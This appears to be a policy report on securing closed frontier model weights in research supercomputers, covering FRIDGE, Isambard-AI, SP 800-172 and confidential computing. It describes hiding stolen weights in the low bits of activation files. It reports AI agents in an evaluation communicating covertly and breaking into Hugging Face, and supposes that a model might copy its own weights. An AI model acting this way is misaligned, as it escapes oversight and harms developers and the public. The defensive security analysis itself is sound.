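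The Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides the duties among three organisations. The body that allocates computing time judges whether a project is suitable. The TRE operator accredits researchers, decides who belongs to each study, manages the data and outputs, and controls logins and encryption. The hosting site looks after the building, the hardware, the network and the isolation of the borrowed computers. It also runs Kubernetes, the software that spreads programs across them. The strength of that isolation depends on each supercomputer's underlying design.

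This division of duties suggests that the developer of a closed model could act as the TRE operator. *K8TRE and FRIDGE* (Harding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that FRIDGE defines the secure space without prescribing what runs in it. A developer could in principle install its own software there, hold the keys, approve the researchers and check the results. The university would provide little more than the isolated hardware, so the developer would have to trust that hardware and its isolation, but not the university's ability to operate a frontier model.

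However, a developer running the enclave would again decide who gets in and what they may take out, which is the main complaint about remote interfaces. An independent operator, perhaps a public institute, would solve that problem, but the developer would have to hand over control to someone else. A programme can't give full control of the same enclave to both the developer and the people who are supposed to check the developer, so extending a secure zone doesn't settle who should run it.

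FRIDGE's legal arrangement may also not suit weights. The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE* explains that the satellite counts as part of the existing TRE, so nobody needs to add the hosting site to the data-sharing agreements. This spares hospitals from renegotiating old contracts, but a developer would probably want a contract that lets it hold the site directly responsible for a leak.

### How far FRIDGE has got

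FRIDGE is more than a design on paper, but its published progress reports describe early tests. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, reported in an undated update that the team had a working prototype that could send jobs from a TRE to a supercomputer and return the results safely. The team was then checking the design of the isolated space on Dawn, with Isambard-AI to follow. In February 2026 O'Reilly invited other centres to try the system from the summer.

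A second project, AIRR-BRIDGE, is meant to show that the design works for real health research. According to DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE*, it has £487,300 and 12 months to connect TREs at the Turing Institute and King's College London to Dawn and Isambard-AI. It includes studies of heart images, breast cancer samples and brain scans. O’Reilly describes the datasets behind the work:

- UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people over many years and holds information on their health, biology and way of life.
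- PharosAI combines images, genetic data and clinical records, with linked samples from 100,000 patients.
- The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare has 170,000 brain MRI images from 40,000 patients.

Cost is a good argument for extending the existing secure zones. AIRR-BRIDGE's budget is about 0.2% of what Isambard-AI cost. A zone for weights would need more security than that budget can pay for, but it wouldn't have to begin with a new building.

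AIRR-BRIDGE should also show whether the design works for many users at once. O'Reilly lists several unsolved problems, such as keeping one shared copy of each dataset, enforcing the provider's access rules, and growing to hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers. The same problems would arise if several teams wanted to study a closed model. But a successful health project would mainly show that honest researchers can work under the rules. Testing whether weights would be safe would also require paying skilled attackers to try to steal a dummy model from the enclave.

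### The nearest European equivalent

Among EuroHPC sites, the nearest equivalent is probably at CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts the LUMI supercomputer. CSC runs national services for sensitive data in which approved researchers work in a closed virtual desktop. These services are separate from LUMI, so they show that a EuroHPC host has relevant experience, but not that a EuroHPC supercomputer has a secure zone. If the EU wanted such a zone, starting with a host like CSC would be easier than asking all nineteen AI factories to build one.

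### Replacing patients with weights: the attacker

Suppose a TRE operator replaces the UK Biobank images on its satellite with the weights of a closed frontier model and keeps the same tunnel, logins and rules.

A secure zone would probably face different threats if it held frontier model weights instead of health data. Health-data zones have to guard against careless researchers, curious ones and criminals. Foreign intelligence services may also want medical records, but the weights of a leading model would be a much more obvious target. White-box research needs at least SL3 on RAND's scale, and protection against state-backed groups starts at SL4.

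Compliance with SP 800-171 doesn't show which of these levels a site has reached, because RAND's levels describe how capable the attacker is. SP 800-171 is based on the government's "moderate" set of controls, a label that refers to how much harm a leak would do. It leaves out controls that are irrelevant to confidentiality, covered elsewhere or mainly the government's job. An organisation can also record lasting exceptions in its security plan and correct temporary weaknesses later. Such exceptions are sensible for a laboratory with an old instrument that is hard to secure, but someone stealing weights may need only one.

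Skilled attackers also weaken the argument that several imperfect checks add up to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that project review, monitoring and output checks each miss one bad attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. Failures to catch careless mistakes may be roughly independent. But a spy would look for a method that gets past all three checks at once, such as a respectable project whose ordinary results contain hidden data. The chance that all three fail could then be close to one in ten.

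At Oak Ridge, CITADEL lets researchers work with some ITAR-controlled data about American military technology on the same supercomputers that serve open science. Because foreign governments want that technology, it is a better comparison for model weights than medical records are, and it shows that a public research centre can handle material that interests states. But ITAR covers technical data of very uneven value, and permission to hold it shows that a site has satisfied the rules, not that it has withstood a serious attempt at theft.

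### Trusting the host

The owner of data in a FRIDGE enclave has to trust the hosting site. O'Reilly says the site "cannot legally look inside" the enclave, but its administrators could if they broke the agreement. He adds that the agreement may not be enough protection for highly sensitive data.

A legal promise from a well-known university gives a hospital strong assurance, because the university has a reputation to protect and little reason to read patients' scans. A model developer has to worry about an administrator who takes a bribe or an attacker who steals the administrator's password, and a contract with the university wouldn't stop either. Encryption on the operator's side protects the weights in storage and in transit, but not while an ordinary chip is computing with them.

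The Turing Institute's proposed answer is a follow-up project, TRUSTEE, which uses confidential computing. The processor keeps data in protected memory that the machine's administrators can't read. It can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, which the owner can check before releasing the key. If this works as intended, administrators who break the agreement still can't see the data or what researchers are doing with it.

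Confidential computing would remove the biggest weakness of FRIDGE for closed weights, but hosts can't yet rely on it. In February 2026 the TRUSTEE team was still evaluating what current processors could do and checking the approach on supercomputers. O'Reilly was also asking hosts whether their chips supported it. It also wouldn't stop an approved researcher from misusing access, because the researcher's experiment needs access to the protected memory.

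### Checking what leaves

Output review works well for the tables and graphs that health researchers usually ask to take out, because a trained checker knows to look for anything that might identify a patient, such as a row that describes only two people.

Copied weights are much harder to recognise. A simple program could spot an exact copy by comparing outgoing files with the model, but it would miss a copy that a researcher had encrypted or hidden inside other numbers, such as the many that interpretability experiments produce.

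A researcher could hide stolen weights in a file of exported activations. A one-gigabyte file holds 250 million values of 32 bits each. Replacing the last 8 bits of every value with a piece of the weights would change each value by at most about 0.003%, which no human checker would notice, and the file would then carry 250 megabytes of stolen data. At that rate, 4,000 files would hold a whole one-terabyte model, or 2,000 if the researcher first compressed the weights to half their size, with some loss of quality.

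Defenders reasonably reply that results can be made smaller and simpler. If the operator rounds every value before release, the hidden bits disappear. If it releases averages and graphs instead of raw activations, a thief has far fewer numbers to hide anything in. Strict limits on outgoing data would protect the weights better than a person checking the results. But the zone would have to add these technical controls, and they would make some experiments impossible.

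Trained models raise another difficulty. In the AIRR-BRIDGE studies, researchers may want to take away a model trained on patient scans, and the checker has to decide whether it reveals anything about the patients. A fine-tuned copy of a closed model differs only slightly from the original, so releasing it would give away nearly the whole asset. An operator used to releasing trained models would have to refuse these requests by default.

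### When one file is the whole asset

Before any research begins, a health-data operator can reduce the harm of a leak by removing names and dates of birth, giving a heart study only the heart scans, and leaving out patients the project doesn't need. A thief who takes 1% of UK Biobank's records harms only 5,000 of its 500,000 participants.

A model needs essentially all of its weights to work, and there is no equivalent of removing the names from a dataset. An operator could show a team only some of the model's layers, which would be enough for certain experiments, but the enclave would still have to hold all the weights to run the model normally. "Safe data" is therefore the part of the Five Safes that helps least in protecting weights.

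A stolen tenth of a patient database is immediately harmful, whereas a tenth of a model's weights is of little use to someone who wants to run the model. If slow, monitored exits force a thief to smuggle the weights out in thousands of small pieces, defenders have thousands of chances to notice. This advantage disappears if the thief finds a fast exit, because the full set could leave in minutes.

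A leak of model weights would also harm different people from a leak of medical records. Patients bear much of the harm when their records leak, and data protection law gives them rights against the organisations involved. If weights leaked, the developer would lose its investment and the public would face whatever a malicious user did with an unrestricted model. Project reviewers trained to protect patients would need new expertise to weigh that risk.

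### What a programme could reuse

Many of the controls still apply to model weights. A committee that approves health projects could also ask why a team needs a model's internals and how much data its experiment returns. Dahan's guidance already requires NAIRR applicants to declare export-controlled code and proprietary datasets, which is a start. Individual logins, training, monitoring, network isolation and encrypted storage are as useful for weights as for medical scans. FRIDGE's written division of duties is equally useful, because many security failures begin when two organisations each assume the other is responsible.

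Because model weights differ from sensitive data, the zone would also need chips that keep the host's administrators out, automatic limits on results, a ban on exporting altered models, and tests by attackers as skilled as those it expects to face. Together these additions would be expensive and would restrict researchers more than a typical TRE does. Some could also require different hardware, which is hard to add to a machine already running.

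A programme could begin with a closed model that its developer has retired, and an improved version of FRIDGE or CITADEL looks like a sensible place to host it. A thief would gain less from stealing it, since better models would be available elsewhere. Safety researchers would get a system they can't examine today, and the operator could find out whether the added controls work. The case for extending a secure zone to hold a developer's newest model is much weaker until somebody has shown that the zone can protect against more than careless researchers and ordinary criminals.

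## The case for a separate tier with its own machines and rules

A developer's newest model needs protection from foreign intelligence services, and that protection is hard to add to a machine built for thousands of users. The designers of a separate tier could plan for state attackers from the start. This argument rests on general security guidance and on what is known about the machines.

### Why a busy machine is hard to defend

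Every user account is a possible way in for an attacker. To take a made-up figure, each account might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken over each year, perhaps with a stolen password, independently of the others. With 2,000 users, roughly what AIRR's portal had early this year, the chance of losing at least one account in a year would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 20 users, it would be about 2%.

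An attacker who takes over an account on an open machine still has to get from the account to the weights, but they start inside the system with permission to run programs. Research computers exist so that people can run their own code at full speed. A flaw in the operating system, the shared storage or the job scheduler could let one user reach another's files. Staff can fix the flaws they know about, but an SL4 attacker on RAND's scale has 100 specialists and a year to find new ones.

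A centre could make its machine safer by banning unfamiliar code, restricting the network and admitting users slowly, but the machine would then no longer do what its funders bought it for.

### What RAND recommends at its upper levels

Many of the measures that RAND lists for its upper levels give an attacker fewer targets. They include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. A programme that sent copies to several hosting sites, so that researchers could use the nearest machine, would give an attacker more targets.

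The people who remain should work through narrow interfaces that answer requests but offer no way to copy the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't need flexible access to all its weights, so ordinary users would lose little. White-box researchers would lose more, and the tier's operators would have to build tools for them.

RAND also recommends isolated networks. A company that sells access to a model has to keep it online, which limits how far it can isolate the machines. A public research tier has no customers who need constant access, so it could disconnect for a week while a team works. It could therefore, in principle, be more isolated than the developer's own commercial service.

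The remaining measures are hardware that protects the weights during computation, physical security, and tests in which skilled outsiders try to steal the model. An open machine could adopt some of these, but it would no longer be open if it were limited to a handful of users or disconnected from the internet.

Developers may not meet the upper levels themselves. In *Security*, an undated talk on research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels. If it is still roughly right, a tier built to SL4 would protect the weights better than most developers do. Developers would have little reason to object to the extra protection, but taxpayers might object to its cost.

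### The enhanced requirements in SP 800-172

SP 800-171, the American standard behind many secure zones, has a supplement, SP 800-172, for sensitive government information that foreign states are likely to target. NIST released the third revision of SP 800-172 on 13 May 2026. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports 80 new controls and 12 withdrawn.

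The supplement deals with the "advanced persistent threat", an attacker with the skill and money to keep trying for a long time and to adapt to the defences. In the September 2025 draft of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) assume that such an attacker may get in despite the best safeguards. The requirements therefore aim to limit the damage and keep the system working, as well as to keep intruders out. Several would suit model weights:

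- Two people must approve sensitive commands, so one bribed administrator can't act alone.
- Selected computers store as little as possible, and some have no disks.
- Staff disable USB ports and similar sockets, or physically remove them, which is the stronger measure.
- Audit records sit on physically separate systems, where an intruder would have more trouble erasing them.
- Hidden markers in the data raise an alarm if someone takes it out.
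- Independent assessors check the system, and testers try to break into it.

The draft also includes citizenship requirements for staff, which would be awkward for an international research programme.

Agencies can limit the requirements to components that hold or protect the sensitive information and components that offer a direct path of attack to them. On a shared machine, the strict rules may therefore have to cover a login server that handles both the open users and the closed weights, or an administrator's laptop used for both. The site has to lock down more of the open machine as the two sides share more components.

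Ross and Pillitteri do accept separation by software as well as by hardware, though, so the claim that a shared machine can never resist a state attacker goes further than NIST does. A more defensible claim is that sharing adds to the work of securing a machine and makes the result harder to trust.

Like SP 800-171, SP 800-172 binds an organisation only through a contract or similar agreement, and Pillitteri and Ross (2026) don't expect agencies to select every requirement. A programme for hosting weights that only promised to "follow SP 800-172" could therefore leave out the difficult parts. The American defence department's contractor scheme is a better model. According to the Wiley alert, companies at its highest level must first pass the level below, then meet 24 named requirements from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 and pass a government assessment. NIST's draft assessment guide also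 permits self-assessment, which seems too weak for assets as valuable as frontier weights.

### A partition, a cluster or a separate facility

A programme could reserve part of an existing machine, put a second machine at the same site, or open a new facility elsewhere. Ross and Pillitteri describe a similar range of physical separation, from different racks in one room to different rooms and locations. The table shows what each option would probably still share with the open machine.

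| | Reserved partition | Separate cluster, same site | Separate facility, same programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Often the same system, divided by software and encryption | Its own | Its own |
| Network | The same internal network, divided by software | Its own inside, perhaps the site's outside connection | Its own |
| Administrators | Usually the same people | The same people unless the site hires a second team | Its own |
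| Suppliers | The same | Probably the same | Probably some of the same |
| Building | The same room | The same building, perhaps a locked room | A different one |

A reserved partition is the cheapest and quickest form of separate tier, and FRIDGE already uses one. But the computers in the partition have previously served ordinary users. An attacker with a normal account could tamper with a computer's firmware, the low-level software that starts it up, and wait for the site to move that computer into the partition. Staff can check the firmware and reload it from a trusted copy, but they would have to do this every time they moved a computer in, and trust that the check works.

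A separate cluster avoids this problem because outsiders never run anything on it. Cambridge's plan to run Sunrise alongside its AIRR machines suggests that a university can manage this. The weak point is the staff, because if the same people run both clusters, a thief who steals one of their passwords on the open cluster may get into the closed one too. A second team would cost a lot, especially if two people had to be present for every sensitive command. Keeping two people on duty for all 168 hours of the week, with each working 37 hours, would take at least nine staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. A tier that closed at night could run with far fewer.

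A separate facility gives the most control over people, cabling and physical access. It takes the longest to build, so it makes most sense for projects still being planned, such as the British machine for 2030 or an EU gigafactory. Even there, the programme would probably buy its chips from one of the same few companies, so a flaw that a supplier introduced by accident, or under government pressure, could affect both the open and closed machines. Ross and Pillitteri suggest using a variety of technologies to reduce this risk, but warn that this adds complexity and can lead to mistakes.

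A partition may be good enough for a retired model. A developer's newest model seems to need at least a separate cluster with its own administrators, and a developer who fears SL4 attackers could reasonably insist on a separate building.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Copying a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

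Limiting outbound transfer speeds so that a terabyte takes 93 days to leave gives the security team three months to notice a theft that would otherwise finish before anyone had read the alert. A separate tier could accept that limit, but an open machine can't, because a climate scientist would have to wait just as long for a terabyte of results.

The bandwidth limit is most reliable when the hardware sets it. An intruder who takes over a router can raise its speed setting, but not beyond what the cable can carry. With a slow cable, the weights would have to be brought in another way, such as on encrypted drives or over a one-way link whose equipment can receive data but not send it.

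Limiting the speed of the outbound connection leaves several gaps. Compressing the weights to half their size cuts the time needed to copy them out to 46 days. A thief could hide the transfer in ordinary traffic by using a tenth of the connection, which would take about two and a half years. An employee could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which is why port controls and searches at the door matter. A developer's most valuable training techniques may fit in a few lines of text, which even a slow connection could send almost instantly.

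A cap on total outgoing data helps against an attacker who is willing to copy the weights slowly. At 1 megabit per second, a connection in constant use carries 10.8 GB a day, or almost four copies of the model in a year. If the site also capped all outgoing data at 100 GB a year, a full copy would take ten years and a half-size copy would take five. By then the model would probably be of little interest.

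White-box researchers would run into these limits every day. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Recording all of them gives 3.2 MB per token. A 1,000-token passage gives 3.2 GB, which would take about seven hours to send out and use 3% of the whole tier's yearly allowance. A million-token study would produce 3.2 TB, or 32 times the yearly allowance.

 

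Researchers would therefore have to analyse the raw activations inside the tier and export only averages, graphs and conclusions. They could still do much interpretability work this way, but the tier would need extra computing and storage for the analysis. Other scientists couldn't check the raw data unless they had access to the tier.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing, the subject of the TRUSTEE project, is meant to protect weights while a chip is computing with them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promotes it as a way to keep proprietary models secure even on machines that several tenants share. If it could do this for a frontier model on a supercomputer, the case for separate machines would be weaker.

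A typical session works like this:

1. The host starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in memory that the processor encrypts and closes to the host's administrators.
2. The processor and the AI chips produce signed records of what they are and what software they have loaded.
3. The developer's key server compares these records with the set-up that the developer approved.
4. If they match, the server releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

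The main processor and the AI chip must both support this. NVIDIA says its H100 chip needs a processor with its own protected environment, and names certain AMD and Intel models. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one standard design, lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 with AMD or Intel processors.

Isambard-AI's Grace Hopper chips are not on that list. The Hopper half belongs to a generation that supports confidential computing, but it is joined to NVIDIA's Grace processor, which uses technology from Arm. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified its confidential computing system. A software update is unlikely to supply a missing hardware feature, so Isambard-AI probably can't offer this protection. JUPITER, the large EuroHPC machine in Germany, also uses Grace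 Hopper chips. Dawn uses Intel accelerators, which NVIDIA's list doesn't cover. Some of NAIRR's varied resources may well qualify, most likely among its commercial clouds.

Model size is also a problem. NVIDIA offers a mode that places eight H100 or H200 chips and the four switches between them in one protected virtual machine. Eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each hold 640 GB, too little for a one-terabyte model. Eight H200s hold about 1.13 TB, which leaves little room for an experiment. Fine-tuning all the weights takes several times the model's size in memory, so the work would spread across many servers.

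That mode also leaves the links between the chips unencrypted, so the tier would still need to control physical access to the hardware. According to a reply in another thread on the forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those links at nearly full speed, but support on the B200 was still to come.

NVIDIA claims that its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 AI chips. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start to offer the system in the second half of this year. One rack should hold a one-terabyte model with plenty of room to spare.

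The programmes therefore can't count on their current machines for confidential computing across many nodes. They could buy rack-scale systems that support it, which favours new hardware for a separate tier over changes to an existing supercomputer. The developer would still have to trust the chip maker's design and signing keys.

### Containing the model

A host must also stop the model from doing harm outside the facility. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents which should have had no contact with each other had exchanged messages, and that hundreds had joined the attack. A university computing centre shouldn't assume that it would control such a test better than a leading developer did.

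White-box research could make containment harder. Researchers may remove a model's safety training, or fine-tune it to find out the worst it can do. If they also let it run commands on an open research computer, it would have fast connections and could reach shared storage and thousands of other users' accounts. It might even try to copy its own weights.

Limiting outbound bandwidth does little to stop hacking commands, which may be only a few hundred bytes long. Even a connection of 1 megabit per second carries 125,000 bytes every second. The tier would also have to control where data can go and what it contains. It could run agents on temporary computers with no stored passwords or outside connection, keep the logs elsewhere, and have someone on duty who can cut the power.

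The tier could reserve its strictest containment for experiments with agents, since a model that reads a fixed text while software records its activations has no tools with which to attack anyone. The Hugging Face incident is not a reason to leave all such research to developers, because it began at a developer.

### Exclusion and idle machines

A facility with a few dozen approved users is hard to reconcile with programmes that exist to widen access. Citizenship rules would add to the problem, because many research groups include people from several countries. The tier's defenders can answer that hardly any outside researchers have white-box access to closed frontier models now, so a small tier with its own budget would take nothing away from other users.

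The tier could also serve people who cannot use it directly. A student without clearance could develop an experiment on an open model, using the open machine, and submit the code. The tier's staff would review it, run it on the closed model and send back a small result. Reviewing unfamiliar code is slow, skilled work, so the queue might be long.

Idle time is harder to avoid on a separate tier. Open machines fill gaps with the next job in the queue, but lending the tier's spare chips to ordinary users would bring back the risks it was built to remove. A rough estimate suggests the waste would be tolerable. A cluster of 256 chips would be about 5% the size of Isambard-AI and, at the same price per chip, would cost about £10 million. If it stood idle half the time over five years, the programme would waste about £1 million of hardware a year. Guards, specialist staff and a secure room would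 add to the cost whether or not anyone was using the machine.

Approved teams could use some of the spare time to run the same experiments on open models for comparison. Operators could also schedule projects in batches, running several in one month and doing maintenance in the next.

The tier would be idle if no developer agreed to send a model, so a programme should get a written commitment from at least one developer before it orders the machines.

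## How Isambard-AI separates users, administrators and jobs

Isambard-AI is the best machine for testing the dispute over shared hardware because its designers have published an unusually full account of its security, including how researchers log in, how administrators work and which protections they had not finished. The design looks strong at keeping out strangers and keeping ordinary users away from the administrators' controls. The designers have published much less about whether one user's program could reach another user's data, which is the most important question for closed weights.

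### One machine for open research and the Institute

The British government announced Isambard-AI shortly before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) explain in *Isambard-AI* that Britain lacked AI supercomputers for open research and AI safety was one of the priorities for the new ones. They wanted the service to feel like a commercial cloud, with a single login, browser-based notebooks and many tenants (projects or organisations that share the hardware).

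The machine also had to serve the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced models. Williams and Alam's spring 2024 presentation, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, lists the Institute among the bodies with a share of the machine, alongside the research funders and the university. When the first phase opened, the AI minister named the Institute among the organisations that would benefit, according to Computer Weekly.

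Isambard-AI had to follow government security rules because it supports the Institute. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes three competing requirements: easy access, full hardware speed and a prescriptive set of security controls. The controls included the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The government's classification policy also applied to some uses, but only at OFFICIAL, its lowest tier.

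A second machine for the Institute would have been hard to build in the time available. The government had asked for a system within 12 months, and the university had one site with 5 megawatts of power. The first hardware arrived in March 2024, and the team built the login and security system in less than six months.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that Isambard-AI's security should protect against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage". If "sponsored" means state-sponsored, this goal overlaps with RAND's SL4. But they set this requirement before the machine was complete, and they didn't say how much money, time or skill they expected the hackers to have.

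### Five zones

Bristol follows NIST SP 800-223, an American guide to supercomputer security, which divides a service into zones. Supercomputing centres have traditionally guarded the perimeter and let the machines inside trust each other, so that programs run as fast as possible. Alam and colleagues combine the zones with "zero trust", a design that checks each request for access regardless of where the user is on the network.

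| Zone | What it is for | Where it runs | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Checking identities and issuing temporary passes | Public cloud | Anyone on the internet can reach the login page |
| Computing | Login nodes and the nodes that run jobs | Modular data centres in Bristol | People with a pass from the access zone |
| Data storage | Users' files | The same data centres | People with a pass from the access zone |
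| Management | Running and repairing the machine | The same data centres | Administrators in a temporary role |
| Security | Collecting logs and raising alerts | Public cloud, in a separate account | Administrators in a temporary security role |

Bristol added the security zone itself. Some connecting services run on separate equipment in the National Composites Centre, the building next to the supercomputer.

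An attacker who breaks into the login website therefore gains access to a cloud account and still has to find a way onto the supercomputer. Williams and Alam said in 2024 that they mainly wanted to limit how far an incident could spread and to keep a reliable record of it.

But these zones separate types of work, not tenants. A biologist, a start-up and the Institute would all run their programs in the computing zone, unless Bristol has made an arrangement that it hasn't described. The management zone is also less strongly separated than the access and security zones. Alam and colleagues describe those two as physically and logically separate from the rest, but the management zone as only logically separate, meaning that network rules and software keep it apart.

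### How a researcher gets in

Most researchers use SSH, a standard way to control a distant computer over an encrypted connection. They go through these steps:

1. The body that allocates computing time sets up a project and invites its lead researcher, who can then invite others. Someone without an invitation can prove who they are and still fail to register.
2. The researcher runs a small program called Clifton on their own computer. It opens the web page of Bristol's identity broker, the service that connects outside logins to the supercomputer.
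3. The broker passes the researcher to MyAccessID, a European login service for academics, and from there to their own university. They log in as they would for university email. This is federated identity, in which Bristol accepts the university's word about who someone is.
4. The broker looks up the researcher's active projects in the user portal.
5. A certificate authority, which is a service that vouches for keys, signs the researcher's public key. The result is a temporary SSH certificate. BriCS, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, now issues certificates that last about 12 hours.
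6. The researcher connects to a jump host, a stripped-down computer that does nothing except forward connections. It checks the certificate and passes the connection to a login node.
7. On the login node, the researcher submits a job to Slurm, the program that manages the queue. Slurm starts the job when enough compute nodes are free.

The certificate works only with the matching private key, which stays on the researcher's computer. The certificate lists a different Linux account for each project, so a researcher on two projects has two accounts with different files. Bristol doesn't hold the passwords of people who log in through their universities, so an attacker can't steal them from Bristol.

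Web notebooks use the same identity check. Their traffic goes through an outbound tunnel that the computing site opens, so the site doesn't have to accept incoming web connections.

Isambard-AI has a good login system for a research computer. The jump hosts are the only equipment at the site that accepts connections from the internet, and they have one open port. They run as a group, so staff can patch one while the others keep working.

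### How an administrator gets in

Administrators use separate accounts and a separate network. Alam and colleagues designed this route for about 20 people, all employed by the Bristol centre. A new administrator gets an account with the identity service of AWS, Amazon's cloud, after at least one colleague has confirmed who they are. They log in with a hardware key, a physical device that nobody can copy by watching someone type.

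The broker then gives the administrator a temporary role, which lets them join a private network run with Tailscale's software, pass through a second jump host that ordinary users can't reach, and log in to the management controls. The cluster has its own list of who may use those controls. An administrator who also runs research jobs has a separate user account for those jobs.

Nobody has an administrator account that covers every service, so someone who steals the credentials of the user portal's administrator shouldn't be able to reconfigure the storage.

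However, any research computer needs some administrators with power over users' data. According to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a project leader who can't open files left by a departed colleague can ask staff to change the files' permissions or owner. If a project held closed weights, the same power would let an administrator open them. A developer would probably want two people to approve each such change, but Bristol's published design doesn't include that rule.

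### Monitoring and the emergency cut-off

Software at the site collects logs from the supercomputer, the jump hosts and the login nodes and forwards them to the security zone, where a program searches the combined logs for signs of an attack. NCC Group, a commercial security company, watches for threats 24 hours a day. The university's central IT department runs the software that forwards the logs, so the Isambard team doesn't control all the evidence about its own conduct.

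People outside the Isambard team can also end one user's SSH connection, or lock everyone out by shutting down all the jump hosts. The administrators' network and the web tunnels have similar switches. Whoever responds to a problem at night can therefore act without first waking an Isambard engineer.

The cut-off stops connections, but it might not stop a theft already under way inside a job. BriCS's *How Isambard works* says that a batch job keeps running after the user logs out. Under BriCS's *Resource Management Model*, administrators can suspend or cancel jobs, and the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* also allow the university to slow data transfers. So Bristol can stop a hostile job, but somebody has to notice it and suspend or cancel it as a separate step.

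Bristol's monitors might have little time to stop someone copying out a model. Williams and Alam's 2024 diagram shows two outside connections of 10 gigabits per second each, with a planned upgrade to two of 100. At full speed, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 400 seconds over the original pair and 40 seconds over the new one. Bristol doesn't publish how quickly its monitors respond or whether an unusually large transfer sets off an alarm.

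### What keeps one job away from another

Commercial clouds usually give each customer a virtual machine and use a layer of software underneath to keep the virtual machines apart. Isambard-AI runs users' programs directly on the hardware ("bare metal"). Alam and colleagues say that isolation by virtual machine "cannot be readily adopted" for programs that need full speed across thousands of chips.

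Bristol instead uses a customised form of sharing that also supports containers, which package a program with the software it needs. Containers provide weaker separation than virtual machines because all containers on a node share the same operating system kernel, so a serious flaw in the kernel could let a program escape its container.

Under the published rules, users also can't run commands with administrator rights or see each other's jobs, and the scheduler wipes a job's temporary local storage when the job ends. BriCS's *Storage spaces* lists the default permissions for each type of folder, which allow only members of a project to open its main folder.

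These permissions apply to storage that every node in the cluster can reach. Each project also has a public folder, and BriCS warns that all users can see anything placed in it, even briefly. A researcher who copied weights there by mistake would expose them to everyone on the machine.

A large closed model would have to use the shared parts of the system. Each compute node has four chips with 96 GB of graphics memory apiece, or 384 GB in total. A one-terabyte model would need at least three nodes, and an experiment would need more. Each node also has only 48 GiB of temporary storage, so the weights would normally sit on the shared file system and travel over the internal network to the chips.

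Alam and colleagues wrote that supercomputing centres had not yet widely adopted encryption for the high-speed network or the parallel file system, and mentioned concerns about performance and function. They also say that all data flowing through their design is encrypted, but they are probably referring to the login and administration routes. A developer could encrypt the weights before uploading them and decrypt them only in the memory of the compute nodes. This would protect the weights in storage and on their way to the nodes, but not the data that the chips exchange while the model runs.

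In 2024, Isambard-AI's designers described both encryption and the separation of tenants on the supercomputer itself as "in progress". They also warned that the zones could confuse people and would become harder to manage as the number of users and services grew.

### What changed in phase 2

The 2024 design ran on phase 1, which has 42 nodes, and the largest reported test of its notebook service had 45 trainees logged in at once. The team installed phase 2, which has 1,320 nodes, in March 2025 and opened it that summer. University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year, so the login system evidently coped with the growth.

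It is harder to tell whether Bristol has finished the isolation. In February 2026 Alam listed "multitenancy and isolation" as a layer of the software but didn't explain how it works.

BriCS's *Job scheduling* lists one general partition for phase 2, covering all 1,320 nodes, with a small pool set aside for short interactive work. It lists no partition for sensitive projects. The smallest job uses one of a node's four chips, and BriCS doesn't state whether jobs from different projects can run on the same node. A project could avoid sharing a node by requesting all four chips.

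Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund get "dedicated access", according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. This could mean reserved nodes or just reserved hours. Services for sensitive data were not yet available in 2026. Alam listed their compliance process as in progress, and the national portal is expected to offer trusted research environments later, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

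Physical security seems to have needed extra work. The supercomputer sits in containers in a car park, with biometric locks and cameras. *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre* (Alam, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site was "not a secure facility" and lists a late introduction to detailed physical security plans among the project's lessons.

Now that phase 2 exists, Bristol could in principle reserve phase 1 for closed weights, because the two phases are physically separate machines with separate storage. Phase 1's 168 chips have about 16 TB of graphics memory, enough for a one-terabyte model and some demanding experiments. But thousands of outsiders' jobs may already have run on those nodes, and the two phases appear to share administrators and a login system. These risks would make phase 1 a poor choice for a developer's newest model, though Bristol could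 use it to test a separate cluster at low cost.

### Whether Bristol has the planned certificates

In 2024, Alam and colleagues planned an independent assessment against the CAF's baseline profile, followed by certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Bristol doesn't appear to have announced either.

The ISO 27001 certificate that Williams and Alam's presentation mentions belongs to Jisc, which runs Britain's academic network, and covers a login service rather than the supercomputer.

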